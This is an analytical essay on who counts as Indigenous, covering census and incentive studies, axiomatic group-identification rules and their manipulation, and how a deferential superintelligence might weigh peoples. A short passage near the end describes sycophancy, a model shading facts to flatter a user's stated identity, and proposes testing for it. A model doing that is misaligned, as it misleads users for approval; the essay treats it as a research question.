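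*Incentives to Identify* (2015) compared how people of mixed ancestry reported their race before and after their state banned affirmative action, the practice of favouring under-represented groups in university admissions and public jobs. People in states without a ban served as a control. After a ban, those who had stood to gain from affirmative action were about 30% less likely to identify with their minority group. People of partly Asian ancestry, for whom the policy could be a disadvantage in admissions, were about 20% more likely to identify as Asian. These are relative changes, so a 30% fall would take the share reporting the minority race from 50 in every 100 to about 35.

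The result is more convincing because the two groups moved in opposite directions. A general fashion for or against reporting minority ancestry would have moved both the same way. But the study covers minorities in general, so the 30% is not an estimate for Native Americans.

A 1988 federal law let tribes run casinos under agreements with their states, and states made these agreements at different times. Some tribes share the profits among their enrolled members. In *American Indian Casinos and Native American Self-Identification*, Antman and Duncan found that when a state allowed tribal casinos, people with American Indian ancestry became more likely to report American Indian as their race, while people who reported no such ancestry became less likely to do so.

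If casinos had drawn many impostors, Native identification would also have risen among people who reported no Native ancestry, but it fell. One explanation is that casinos made tribal membership more valuable and its boundaries more visible, which made casual claims harder. A weakness of the design is that ancestry was also self-reported. If a casino prompted someone to report both a Native ancestor and a Native race, that person would appear as a descendant who had started to identify as Native.

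Nobody receives casino money or a university place for a census answer, since tribes check their own rolls and admissions officers don't see the form. People who changed their answers therefore gained nothing directly by doing so, which makes it difficult to call the change deception. They may have been matching what they said elsewhere, or the benefit may have changed how they thought about an ancestor they had always known about. Either way, an incentive can change sincere self-identification, and a test of sincerity would not remove its effect.

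### The 2020 census

The number of people identifying as American Indian or Alaska Native in the US census, alone or with another race, rose 85% between 2010 and 2020, from 5.2 million to 9.7 million, while the whole population grew by about 7%. Even if births had raised the Native population by 15%, more than 3.5 million of the increase would remain unexplained.

The Census Bureau changed both the question and the way it coded the answers between 2010 and 2020, so the increase in people counted as American Indian does not necessarily reflect a rush for benefits. The 2020 form gave people who ticked "White" or "Black" a space to write in their origins, which the 2010 form had not. The Bureau also recorded up to 200 characters of each written answer instead of 30, and up to six groups instead of two. Someone who ticked "White" and wrote "Irish, Cherokee" in 2020 counted as both white and American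 Indian, while the same person ticking the same box in 2010 would have counted only as white.

The form also gave examples of American Indian groups for the first time in decades, including "Mayan" and "Aztec". This seems to have had a large effect. The number of people reporting American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race rose by about 795,000, and about 790,000 of them were Hispanic. The number who were not Hispanic rose only from 2,247,000 to 2,252,000.

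| | 2010 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, alone or with another race | 5.22 million | 9.67 million | +85% |
| Native and at least one other race | 2.29 million | 5.94 million | +160% |
| Native alone | 2.93 million | 3.73 million | +27% |
| Native alone, not Hispanic | 2.247 million | 2.252 million | +0.2% |

The Bureau's annual American Community Survey, which still used the old question in 2019, allows a rough estimate of how much of the rise came from the new procedure. It put the 2019 total at about 5.7 million, only half a million more than in 2010. The other 4 million or so, about nine-tenths of the increase, appeared in the single year when the question and coding changed. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the survey's weights relied on population estimates built up from the 2010 count. Even so, a surge of opportunism is unlikely to explain much of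 the rise.

Some people start reporting an Indigenous identity and others stop. Carolyn Liebler, Renuka Bhaskar and Sonya Porter (2016) linked the census records of 3.1 million people who had reported being American Indian in 2000, 2010 or both. Many had changed their answer between the two censuses, and those who added the identity were similar in number and characteristics to those who dropped it. Benefits can't easily explain why so many people stopped reporting it.

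Comparisons of this kind may soon end. Rickert (2026) reports in *Removing Race From the 2030 Census* that the Census Bureau proposed in September to drop race and ethnicity from the next census.

### Kuper's objection to the category

Kuper thinks abuse is the predictable result of a bad idea. In New Humanist, he argues that the Indigenous movement assumes that descendants of a country's original inhabitants should have privileged rights to its resources, and that everyone else is a guest. European far-right parties favour the same principle. Peoples migrate, merge and change their languages, so a court that tries to identify the rightful heirs by culture will exclude people who have the ancestry but have lost the culture. The court then falls back on descent and ends up counting grandparents. Kuper calls this the "Nuremburg principle", after the Nazi race laws.

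His example from Labrador is stronger than his rhetoric. Families of European origin known as Settlers had lived among the Inuit for generations, intermarried with them and shared their languages and way of life. The government excluded them from collective land claims because they could not prove Aboriginal ancestry, but a lifelong resident of St John's who spoke no native language might qualify by descent.

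Kuper argues that once access to land depends on ancestry, people start to describe themselves by their ancestry. South Africa gave the Khomani San rights in a Kalahari game reserve, although only about a dozen people still spoke their language. One local man said he was not a San but was part of them, because his grandmother had been a "pure San" with the right physical features. Neighbours whom apartheid had classed as Coloured were disadvantaged again. Outside expectations also distorted the claim, because donors considered San who kept goats less authentic, although many San relied on goats to survive.

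Barnard, once Kuper's student, agrees that "indigenous people" is a poor anthropological concept but defends it as a legal one. He compares it to "refugee", which describes a person's relation to states rather than a kind of person. He considers no single feature essential but gives the most weight to non-dominance and self-definition. Justin Kenrick and Jerome Lewis made a related reply in 2004, arguing that the rights are a remedy for ongoing dispossession and discrimination rather than a privilege based on descent. The African Commission's decision not to require first occupation supports both replies.

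Barnard would have no problem classing Afrikaners as an Indigenous people if they truly believe they are one, though he adds that rejection by other Indigenous peoples might disqualify them. Afrikaners have not controlled the state since 1994, so they could meet his two main criteria, belief and political weakness. Those criteria are therefore not enough to distinguish Afrikaners from the San. The account based on dispossession can distinguish them because it depends on who took whose land.

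These replies concern which groups qualify. Kuper's argument is weakest there, because descent from earlier inhabitants is often part of the test but rarely all of it. His argument is stronger for individuals, since most peoples and states do use descent to decide who belongs, and the man with the San grandmother was responding sensibly to that. But descent need not be the only criterion. The Labrador Inuit land agreement of 2005, signed two years after Kuper published his critique, allowed some long-established Settler families with no Inuit ancestry to qualify.

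Kuper would prefer policies that address poverty and local problems without sorting people by origin. Such policies would remove the reason to claim indigenous ancestry, but they would also treat a people whose forest the state took twenty years ago like any other poor community. Disability pensions, like most benefits, attract some false claims, but governments don't usually abolish them for that reason.

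### How common are false group claims?

Nobody knows how many claims to be Indigenous are false. The published cases were investigated because somebody was already suspicious or because the claimant was prominent enough to justify a long investigation. If a thousand groups claimed to be Indigenous peoples and journalists exposed ten of them, the news coverage would be the same whether twenty of the claims were false or two hundred.

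Official refusals don't provide the missing figure, because some result from lost records and groups that expect to fail may never finish a petition. The studies of individuals don't provide it either. An increase of four million people in a census category doesn't show that any new group has claimed a territory, and a few organisers can create a group without changing the census count.

A real estimate would need a list of all the groups that have made a claim, a random sample from that list, and an investigation of each sampled group as thorough as Grist's, with equal effort spent looking for evidence for and against the group's claim. No such study exists. Researchers would also have to choose the criteria first, and the answer for the Basters would depend on that choice even if every fact were known.

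## Comparing rules for deciding who belongs

Nobody knows how many claims are false, but an examiner can compare rules for judging them by applying each rule to the same statements and seeing who qualifies. Economists and computer scientists have compared rules this way since the 1990s, under the name "group identification". In their model, everyone states who belongs to a group, and a rule turns the statements into a membership list.

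### The model and its axioms

The philosopher Kasher and the economist Rubinstein set out the standard version in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997). Their "J" can be any group, though they had practical cases in mind, such as who counts as a Jew under Israel's Law of Return.

A society N has n members. Each member i names a set of people, Jᵢ, whom he or she considers to be Js, and may or may not include himself or herself. A rule takes all n sets and produces a single set J, the official list. Majority voting is such a rule, and so is letting one official decide. Kasher and Rubinstein proposed five axioms for a reasonable rule:

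- **Consensus.** A person whom everyone names belongs, and a person whom nobody names does not. If j ∈ Jᵢ for every i, then j ∈ J; if j ∉ Jᵢ for every i, then j ∉ J.
- **Symmetry.** Two people in mirror-image positions get the same answer. Persons j and k are in such positions if they name the same third parties, the same third parties name them, they hold the same view of themselves, and they hold the same view of each other. Then j ∈ J if and only if k ∈ J.
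- **Monotonicity.** Gaining a supporter never costs a person a place, and losing one never earns it. If i ∈ J and the only change is that some k who had left i out now names i, then i is still in J.
- **Independence.** A person's status depends only on the opinions about that person and on which other people belong. If two sets of statements contain the same opinions about i and lead to the same result for everyone else, they lead to the same result for i.
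- **The Liberal Principle.** If at least one person names himself or herself, the list is not empty. If at least one person does not, the list does not include everybody. In symbols, if i ∈ Jᵢ for some i, then J ≠ ∅; if i ∉ Jᵢ for some i, then J ≠ N.

Only the liberal rule, or pure self-identification by persons, satisfies all five. Under this rule, J = {i : i ∈ Jᵢ}, so a person belongs if he or she claims to belong, and nobody else's opinion matters.

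Suppose a rule rejects Daniel, who names himself. If everyone else who named Daniel stops doing so, the rule still rejects him, by Monotonicity. Let M be the set of people the rule then accepts.

Now suppose instead that Daniel and the members of M each name only themselves, and everyone else names nobody. Consensus excludes everyone else, because nobody names them. Daniel and the members of M are in equivalent positions, so Symmetry requires the rule to admit all of them or none. Rejecting them all would leave the list empty, which the Liberal Principle forbids because Daniel names himself. The rule must therefore admit them all, including Daniel.

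But in both situations Daniel is the only person who names Daniel, and the other people who belong are the same. Independence therefore requires the same answer for him in both, but the rule gave different answers, which is a contradiction. The same argument in reverse shows that a rule can't admit someone who doesn't name themselves.

### Which axiom does the work

The Liberal Principle is the only axiom that gives special force to what people say about themselves. It forbids only two extreme lists, but Symmetry and Independence extend that force to all other cases. Without the Liberal Principle, quite different rules are possible, such as one that admits only the people whom everyone names, which satisfies the other four axioms.

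Anyone who dislikes pure self-identification therefore has an obvious axiom to reject. Kasher rejected it in his earlier work because he didn't think it followed from fairness alone. He and Rubinstein suggest that fairness may require some self-determination in political groups but not in professional ones, which is sensible, since calling oneself a surgeon doesn't make one a surgeon. They call their analysis "a purely logical exercise" and deny that the theorem supports the liberal rule in any actual dispute.

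Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, proved that three of the five axioms are enough. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, identify these as Symmetry, Independence and the Liberal Principle. Kasher and Rubinstein had thought all five were necessary, but some of their supporting examples were wrong. One was a rule that admits just the people who name only themselves, which they thought broke Monotonicity alone. If everyone names everyone, that rule admits nobody, so it also breaks Consensus and the Liberal Principle.

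Fioravanti and Tohmé tried replacing the Liberal Principle with axioms that give people power over the membership of others, as parents have over a child's religion. One of these axioms gives every person the final say over somebody, not necessarily themselves. In a society of more than two people, that axiom and Symmetry again leave only the liberal rule. No one can have two final deciders, so each person decides for exactly one person. Unless everybody decides for themselves, two people in mirror-image positions can get different answers from different deciders, which violates Symmetry.

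A weaker replacement gives at least two people half of this power. For example, their support may be enough to admit someone, but their opposition is not enough to exclude that person. Several rules satisfy this weaker condition, including unanimity and a rule that admits anyone with one supporter.

The most demanding replacement requires the list to include someone if anyone names anyone, and to exclude someone if anyone leaves anyone out. Combined with Consensus, Monotonicity and Independence, the first requirement allows only the one-supporter rule and the second allows only unanimity, so no rule meets all five conditions.

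Miller (2008), in *Group identification*, derived self-identification without any liberal axiom. He required that splitting a question in two should not change the answer. Majority voting fails this requirement. Suppose one of three judges thinks a woman is both Tarrin and a fisher, another thinks she is Tarrin but not a fisher, and the third thinks she is a fisher but not Tarrin. A majority would put her on the Tarrin list and on the fishers' list, but only one judge would put her on a list of Tarrin fishers. Miller's requirement leaves only rules in which a single opinion settles each person's membership. If the rule also may not depend on people's names, that opinion must be the person's own.

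This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't show that people are reliable judges of themselves. A single well-informed elder who decided every case would be just as consistent.

### Consent rules

Samet and Schmeidler proposed a compromise between self-identification and majority voting. In its general form, which Yang and Dimitrov (2018), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, set out, a consent rule has two thresholds, s and t:

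- A person who names himself or herself belongs if at least s people, including that person, agree.
- A person who does not name himself or herself is left out if at least t people, including that person, agree.

If s and t are both 1, this is the liberal rule. Raising s makes it harder to join, and raising t makes it harder to stay out. For Indigenous membership t should surely be 1, because a higher t allows others to enrol someone who says she does not belong. With t at 1 and s at 2 or more, the rule combines self-identification with acceptance by others, two parts of the three-part test that many courts use.

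Samet and Schmeidler also required that s + t be no more than n + 2, which prevents people from getting in by denying that they belong. Suppose that five people break this limit by using s = 5 and t = 5. A woman who names herself and has three supporters is one short of s, so the rule rejects her. If she then disowns the group, only two people, including her, object to her membership. That is fewer than t, so the rule admits her.

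*Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998) presents an earlier version of the idea that uses one threshold for both purposes. The threshold can range from 1 (the liberal rule) to just over half the population (majority rule). This is equivalent to giving people extra votes on their own membership. In a society of five with a threshold of 2, each person has three votes on his or her own case and everyone else has one, so that person needs one supporter to reach a majority of four out of seven votes.

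A consent rule still counts the opinion of anyone in the society, so three strangers can supply the support a claimant needs. Group acceptance is supposed to come from members, but a rule can't count only members' opinions until it is settled who the members are.

### Starting from a seed

Samet and Schmeidler discuss this circularity by asking how hobbits alone could decide who is a hobbit. One way is to require that, once a rule has produced a list of hobbits, the list would stay the same if non-hobbits changed their opinions about the people on it.

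They proved that this requirement and three others together again imply the liberal rule. One of the three is a stricter form of Independence, under which a person's status depends only on the opinions about that person, and not on who else belongs. If someone else's opinion could ever change the decision about Daniel, that other person might turn out to be an outsider. Under strict Independence, the decision can't take into account whether that person belongs, so the only opinion that can safely be used is Daniel's own.

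A rule can avoid this result by giving up strict Independence and building the list in stages. It starts with a seed, a first set of members chosen without relying on group acceptance. It then adds everyone whom at least one member of the seed names, then everyone whom those new members name, and so on until nobody new comes in. Dimitrov, Sung and Xu (2006), in *Procedural Group Identification*, compare two seeds:

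- **The consensus seed** contains the people whom everybody in the society names. Kasher, who invented this version, called them the "incontrovertible core".
- **The self-named seed** contains everyone who names himself or herself.

Either seed ends the circularity, because the first members don't need other members to accept them. Undisputed peoples like the Inuit played a similar part in the UN Working Group's peer challenges. Kasher argues that one member's support should be enough because every accepted member may have a different idea of what belonging means, and a fair method should take account of them all.

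The choice of seed matters most for people outside the consensus list. Under the consensus seed, such a person gains nothing by naming himself unless everyone else already names him. Under the self-named seed, doing so gets him in and lets him bring in others. The self-named procedure therefore always admits everyone the consensus procedure admits, and often many more. Kasher and Rubinstein conceded that it is hard to justify choosing one seed over the other.

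### Five people and four rules

Five people are asked who is Tarrin. Mara is an elder whom everyone accepts as Tarrin. Ivo fishes in the valley. His cousin Lena grew up in town, and only she and Ivo say she is Tarrin. Daniel bases his claim on a family story about his great-grandmother. He counts Nora as Tarrin too because she is his cousin, but she does not consider herself Tarrin.

| Opinion of | Mara | Ivo | Lena | Daniel | Nora |
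|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ivo | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lena | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Daniel | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Nora | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **Total yes** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each row shows one person's opinions, and each column shows what the five think of one person. The four rules produce four different lists:

| Rule | Working | Members |
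|---|---|---|
| Liberal rule | Everyone but Nora names himself or herself | Mara, Ivo, Lena, Daniel |
| Consent rule, s = 3 and t = 1 | Of those four, only Mara and Ivo have three or more votes | Mara, Ivo |
| Consensus seed | Mara is the seed; she names Ivo, and Ivo names Lena | Mara, Ivo, Lena |
| Self-named seed | Mara, Ivo, Lena and Daniel are the seed; Daniel names Nora | All five |

The consensus procedure admits Lena because Ivo, who is Tarrin, vouches for her. The consent rule counts everyone's vote equally and rejects her because she has only two votes, her own and Ivo's. Lowering s to 2 would admit her but not Daniel.

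Under the self-named seed, Nora becomes Tarrin even though she says she is not, because a man whom no other Tarrin accepts says she is. The consensus procedure can also enrol people against their will, if a member names them. A sensible version for real use would add only people who also name themselves.

In *Who Is a J?*, Kasher and Rubinstein describe a stricter procedure, in which newcomers must name themselves and win the support of all the accepted members. If "all" means everyone accepted so far, this procedure would admit Ivo here but not Lena, because Mara does not name her. Junker (2022) points out in *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* that the looser procedures often admit either nobody or nearly everybody. Finland's old electoral roll had some of the same tendency to grow.

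### Adding, removing and bribing participants

Computer scientists have studied how an outsider could get particular people onto the list. Yang and Dimitrov looked at adding participants, removing them and splitting the society for two rounds of voting. Erdélyi, Reger and Yang (2017), in *The Complexity of Bribery and Control in Group Identification*, added bribery, in which the outsider pays people to change their opinions.

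| Rule | Adding people | Removing people | Bribing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal rule | No effect | No effect | Works only on the claimants themselves |
| Consent rule with t = 1 and s of 2 or more | Can work, but hard to plan | No effect | Can work; hard to plan if s is large |
| Consensus seed | Can work, but hard to plan | Can work, and easy to plan | One bribe is enough if the seed has a member |
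| Self-named seed | Can work, but hard to plan | No effect | One bribe is always enough |

"No effect" means that the method can never get a rejected person in. "Hard to plan" means that finding the best plan belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every large case. Erdélyi and colleagues had concluded that bribery under a consent rule is easy to plan when t is 1, but Junker (2022) showed in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* that this is true only if s stays fixed as the society grows.

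The self-named seed does worst, because an outsider can pay any one person to name himself and a thousand friends, and the procedure admits them all. The consensus seed has the same weakness if one of its members takes a bribe, and it is also easy to sabotage. If Daniel crosses out Mara's name, nobody has everyone's support, so the seed is empty and the Tarrin have no members.

Erdélyi and colleagues conclude that consent rules with s and t of at least 3 resist manipulation best. But a t of 3 would let others enrol people who say that they don't belong, and making manipulation hard to plan is weak protection in practice, because a fraudster needs only a plan that works, not the most efficient one. If s is 3, three friends can get in together by all naming one another, a plan they could work out without a computer. Raising s means such a ring needs more people, but it also shuts out people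 like Lena, whose relatives are few or far away.

The liberal rule's immunity to adding and removing people also makes it seem harder to manipulate than it is. Each person can get in with one false statement about himself, even though others can't manipulate the result because their opinions don't count.

*Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021), part of the same research, suggests measuring how secure a decision is by counting how many opinions would have to change to reverse it. Lena is one vote short under the consent rule with s = 3, while Daniel is two short. Under the consensus seed, Daniel needs only one of the three members to name him. An appeals board could use this count to identify close cases that deserve a second look.

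These studies mostly assume that participants answer honestly unless someone bribes them. Samet and Schmeidler show that this is reasonable under a consent rule if each person's wish to include or exclude someone does not depend on who else gets in, because no one can then do better than to name the list they want. But the list a person wants may differ from the one they believe is correct. A competitor for the Tarrin fishing grounds could sincerely want Ivo off the list while knowing that he is Tarrin.

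### How often a check goes wrong

A body that looks at evidence, such as a court or a tribal enrolment office, can be right or wrong in a way that a rule for adding up opinions can't. Suppose that its check wrongly rejects 10% of genuine claimants and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. How well it does depends on who applies:

| Out of 1,000 claimants | If 800 are genuine | If 200 are genuine |
|---|---|---|
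| Genuine claimants excluded | 80 | 20 |
| Other claimants admitted | 10 | 40 |
| Total admitted | 730 | 220 |
| Share of those admitted who do not qualify | 1.4% | 18.2% |
| Share of those rejected who are genuine | 29.6% | 2.6% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. If most claimants are genuine, false exclusion is the main problem, and almost three in ten rejected claimants should have been admitted. If most claimants are not genuine, nearly one in five of those admitted should have been rejected.

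A stricter check might reject 20% of genuine claimants and accept only 1% of the others. With 800 genuine claimants, it excludes 80 more of them and keeps out only 8 more of the others, so it is worth using only if a false inclusion does at least ten times as much harm as a false exclusion. With 200 genuine claimants, it excludes 20 more of them and keeps out 32 more of the others, so it is worth using even if a false inclusion does somewhat less harm than a false exclusion.

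An examiner who doesn't know how many claims are genuine therefore can't tell how strict to be from the accuracy of the test alone.

### When a false claim pays

The share of genuine claimants also depends on what the status brings. Take a man who knows that he does not qualify. Let B be the benefit he would gain, d the chance that the check catches him, P the penalty if it does, and C the cost of making the claim. If he cares only about the average result, a false claim pays when

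(1 − d)B − dP − C > 0,

which is the same as

d < (B − C) / (B + P).

If a claim costs $500 to make, deterring him requires these chances of detection:

| Benefit | Penalty | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | none | 95% |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | 32% |
| $100,000 | none | 99.5% |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 83% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

Without a penalty, a check that catches 95% of false claimants would not deter anyone from seeking the $100,000, because a false claim would still bring in $5,000 on average and cost $500. A penalty of about $4,740 for those caught would remove the profit.

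A false claim is also more likely to succeed if the claimant can keep trying. If ten funders each run an independent check of this kind, the chance that at least one accepts a false claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the other funders then treat that acceptance as proof, the claimant can gain far more than one grant.

Large penalties can also deter genuine claimants. If the check wrongly rejects one in ten genuine claimants, and every rejected claimant must pay $100,000, a genuine claimant seeking a $10,000 benefit loses $1,000 on average. Penalties should therefore apply only to proven deception, such as a forged document. Higher application fees also deter genuine claimants, especially poor ones. Making the benefit revocable is better, because it lowers the benefit's value to claimants who expect to be exposed but barely changes it for those who don't.

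Membership rules affect the same calculation. Under the liberal rule, d is zero, so a false claim is worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeds the cost of speaking up. Under a consent rule, C includes the price of s − 1 supporters' votes, which may be low if the supporters expect to share the benefit.

None of this deters people who sincerely believe a mistaken family story, because they don't expect anyone to catch them. Benefits can also change what people sincerely say about themselves, as the studies of casinos and affirmative action suggest, so less deliberate fraud would not necessarily mean less false inclusion.

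### What the model takes for granted

Group identification rules determine who belongs to a group. If the forty River Nation families all name one another, the liberal rule, every consent rule and both seeded procedures admit all of them, and any rule that satisfies Consensus must do the same. The resulting list of members is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the River Nation is an Indigenous people.

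Kasher and Rubinstein come closer to sorting peoples in another part of their paper, where each person divides the whole society into groups. Majority voting can produce contradictory groupings. Suppose one person puts Mara, Ivo and Lena together, another separates Lena from the other two, and another separates Mara from the other two. Majorities then put Mara with Ivo and Ivo with Lena, but not Mara with Lena.

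Suppose a rule must put two people in the same group when everyone does so, and must decide about each pair only from opinions about that pair. Kasher and Rubinstein show that the only such rules are oligarchies, in which a fixed set of people must all agree before any two people count as members of the same group. An oligarchy would be a poor way to decide whether the northern and southern Halvek are one people, since any single oligarch could divide them.

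Cho and Ju (2017) extend the original model to several named groups at once, such as the 18 ethnic categories in the United Kingdom's 2011 census or the 56 in China's 2010 census. But whoever wrote the census form had already decided which groups exist.

The model also takes the set of judges, N, as given. If N contains only the people of the valley, the Tarrin decide about Daniel. If it also contains everyone in the capital, the consensus seed could disappear because one official there has never heard of Mara. The model initially gives every opinion equal weight, so Daniel's view of Mara counts as much as Mara's view of Daniel, whatever either knows.

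One could apply the same rules to peoples by treating each people as a single participant. The undisputed peoples would form the seed and vouch for others. But someone would still have to decide which groups get a vote, and a people that split in two would get a second vote.

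## Whose word a superintelligence should take about membership

So far, a successful claim to be an Indigenous people has brought land, money or a place at a meeting. Suppose it brought influence over a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. On questions of how humans should live, this superintelligence defers to the choices of individuals and groups instead of following its own judgment. A group that counts as a people gets weight in the superintelligence's decisions, a veto over projects that affect the group, or a territory that the superintelligence leaves alone. The River Nation's forty families would have more to gain from that than from anything a ministry could offer.

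No such system exists, and the proposals that come closest don't give peoples a weight of their own. But each needs a rule about whose choices count, and peoples are natural candidates because international law already gives them rights as groups.

### Who counts in proposals for a deferential AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI gives him box B. The superintelligence would work out what everyone alive would want under these conditions and act where those wishes agree, and its programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

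In this scheme, a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, and blocking an action takes less agreement than starting one. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky came to see these rules as ones that humanity might choose later, not as necessary parts of the starting design.

Under this scheme, a people has no standing apart from its members. The Tarrin would count only through their individual wishes, and a few hundred individuals who care deeply about a river could prevail over a large population that barely cares. The Tarrin would gain nothing by calling themselves a people, since the superintelligence would act on those wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the scheme to "currently existing humans", which leaves out members of a people who were killed in massacres.

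Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Humanity could decide in the same way to give peoples extra weight. But that would put small peoples in roughly the position Indigenous peoples have been in under states, with large populations voting on whether they count.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that anyone who designs an AI to follow society's views must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The designers can't leave these choices to the AI or to society, because society's answer depends on whom they ask and how they combine the replies. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. This is Jennings's puzzle about who decides who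 the people are, and making the machine more intelligent does not solve it.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call for AI developers to use social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. They ask which humans should give feedback to an AI and whether everyone's feedback should count equally. They also consider building separate systems for populations that disagree deeply. Developers could divide people in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's feedback first and then form groups from it. Conitzer and colleagues worry that building separate systems might divide people unnecessarily and set the systems against each other.

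### Groups and identities in today's systems

Developers already combine human judgments when they train chat models. People compare pairs of answers, software learns from the comparisons to score answers, and training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable. Under idealised conditions, it ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels, so a small people that finds an answer intolerable counts the same as an equal number of others who mildly dislike it.

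Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to sort the evaluators into clusters, by demographics or by the pattern of their answers, and learn a separate score for each cluster. This represents a minority's views separately, but an engineer or an algorithm decides who is in which group, and nobody has to ask the members. A different method learns several scores that together reproduce the overall disagreement, without first assigning anyone to a group.

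People who know how their feedback will be used may also distort it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that evaluators can gain by misreporting their preferences under the standard method. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with scores out of 10. Two evaluators give an answer a 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, so the honest scores average 5. By reporting 0, the third evaluator lowers the average to 4. This doesn't work if the system uses the median, the middle score, which stays at 6. But the median gives no protection against invented voters. If the third evaluator submits a 3 under three names, the scores are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3.

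Users also make identity claims directly to chat models, which usually have only the user's text to go on. Developers publish documents about how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct Anthropic intends for its model, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's framework as partly a target, not a claim that its models already meet it. These documents are evidence of developers' intentions, but how a model treats a user who says she is Saami has to be tested.

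The obvious worry is sycophancy, in which a model seeks the user's approval at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds that researchers have not clearly separated it from personalisation, which means adapting answers to the user. If a model describes the Tarrin land claim more favourably to a user who says she is Tarrin, it might be choosing the details that matter to her or flattering her. A good experiment would ask the same factual questions under several stated identities and compare every answer with the record. Changing the facts to suit the stated identity would be sycophancy.

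### What a people gains by splitting

Suppose ten peoples have 100 members each and the superintelligence gives every people equal weight, so each has 10%. One of them then splits into two peoples of 50 that still want the same things. There are now eleven peoples, and the two halves together have 2/11 of the weight, or 18.2%.

A gentler rule weights each people by the square root of its membership. With ten peoples of 100 members each, every people has a weight of 10 out of a total of 100. If one people splits in half, each half has a weight of about 7.07, and their combined share rises from 10% to 13.6% (14.14 out of 104.14). If weight is instead proportional to membership, their combined share stays at 10%.

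| Weight of each people | Before | Splits into 2 | Splits into 10 | Splits into 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 18.2% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| Square root of membership | 10% | 13.6% | 26.0% | 52.6% |
| Membership | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last column, each member counts as a separate people. A minimum size would prevent that but would also exclude genuine peoples with few survivors.

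Giving large peoples more weight per member has the opposite fault, because it rewards merging. If weight followed the square of membership, two peoples of 100 could merge and raise their combined share of the total weight from 20% to 33.3%. Weighting by headcount is the only rule that rewards neither splitting nor merging. Under such a rule, a people of two must weigh the same as two peoples of one, a people of three the same as three peoples of one, and so on, so weight must be proportional to membership.

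The northern and southern Halvek might separate over a sincere quarrel rather than as a trick, but the effect on shares would be the same. Equal weight also pressures peoples to split even if they don't want to. If nine of the ten peoples split in two, the tenth's share falls from 10% to 5.3%. If all ten split, there are twice as many councils, and each original people's combined share is 10% again.

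Under a veto rule, a people that splits into two halves that agree on everything can block no more than it could before. But giving every people a veto over everything quickly becomes unworkable as the number of peoples grows. If each people objects to 1% of proposals, independently of the others, ten peoples would let through about 90% of proposals, a hundred about 37%, and a thousand fewer than one in 20,000. The holder of each new veto can also sell it.

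A people that splits in two doubles its total territory if the superintelligence gives every people a standard allotment. If peoples instead get the land they historically held, the two new peoples only divide the same land.

### Can anything beyond headcount be justified?

A group gains by splitting only if group status adds to the weight its members already have as persons. The easiest response would be to give group status no extra weight, but counting only individuals also has a serious flaw.

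Baum (2024) observes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that counting only living people rewards those who killed others. If one people has 400 members and nine others have 100 each, the first makes up 30.8% of the total. If a massacre then kills 300 of its members, its share falls to 10%. An AI that goes by current numbers would accept the new share as fair, a principle Baum calls "might makes right". The genocide of Indigenous peoples has had this effect on a large scale. Baum adds that Indigenous peoples tend to give more moral value to nature and future generations, so an AI that follows today's population will probably give both too little weight. Nobody can say exactly how large these peoples would otherwise have been, partly because imported diseases caused many of the deaths.

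Another argument for group status is that headcount can leave a small people permanently outvoted on the matters that concern it most. If 100 Tarrin share a region with 900 city residents who want a reservoir, the Tarrin will lose every vote on flooding their valley. That is a good reason to give them control over the valley, but not to give them extra weight over tax rates in a distant country.

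Square-root weight also has a mathematical defence. If the members of a large group vote as independently as tossed coins, one member's chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size. Weighting each group by the square root of its size compensates for this, giving everyone about the same chance of affecting the final result. But members of a people share a history and often vote alike, so the assumption of independence fits them badly. The argument also assumes that the list of groups is already settled.

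The equality of persons counts against all of these. If a people of 100 has the same weight as a people of 10,000, each member of the smaller people has a hundred times the influence of a member of the larger one. Under the square-root rule, each has ten times the influence. Anyone who belongs to no recognised people might have no influence.

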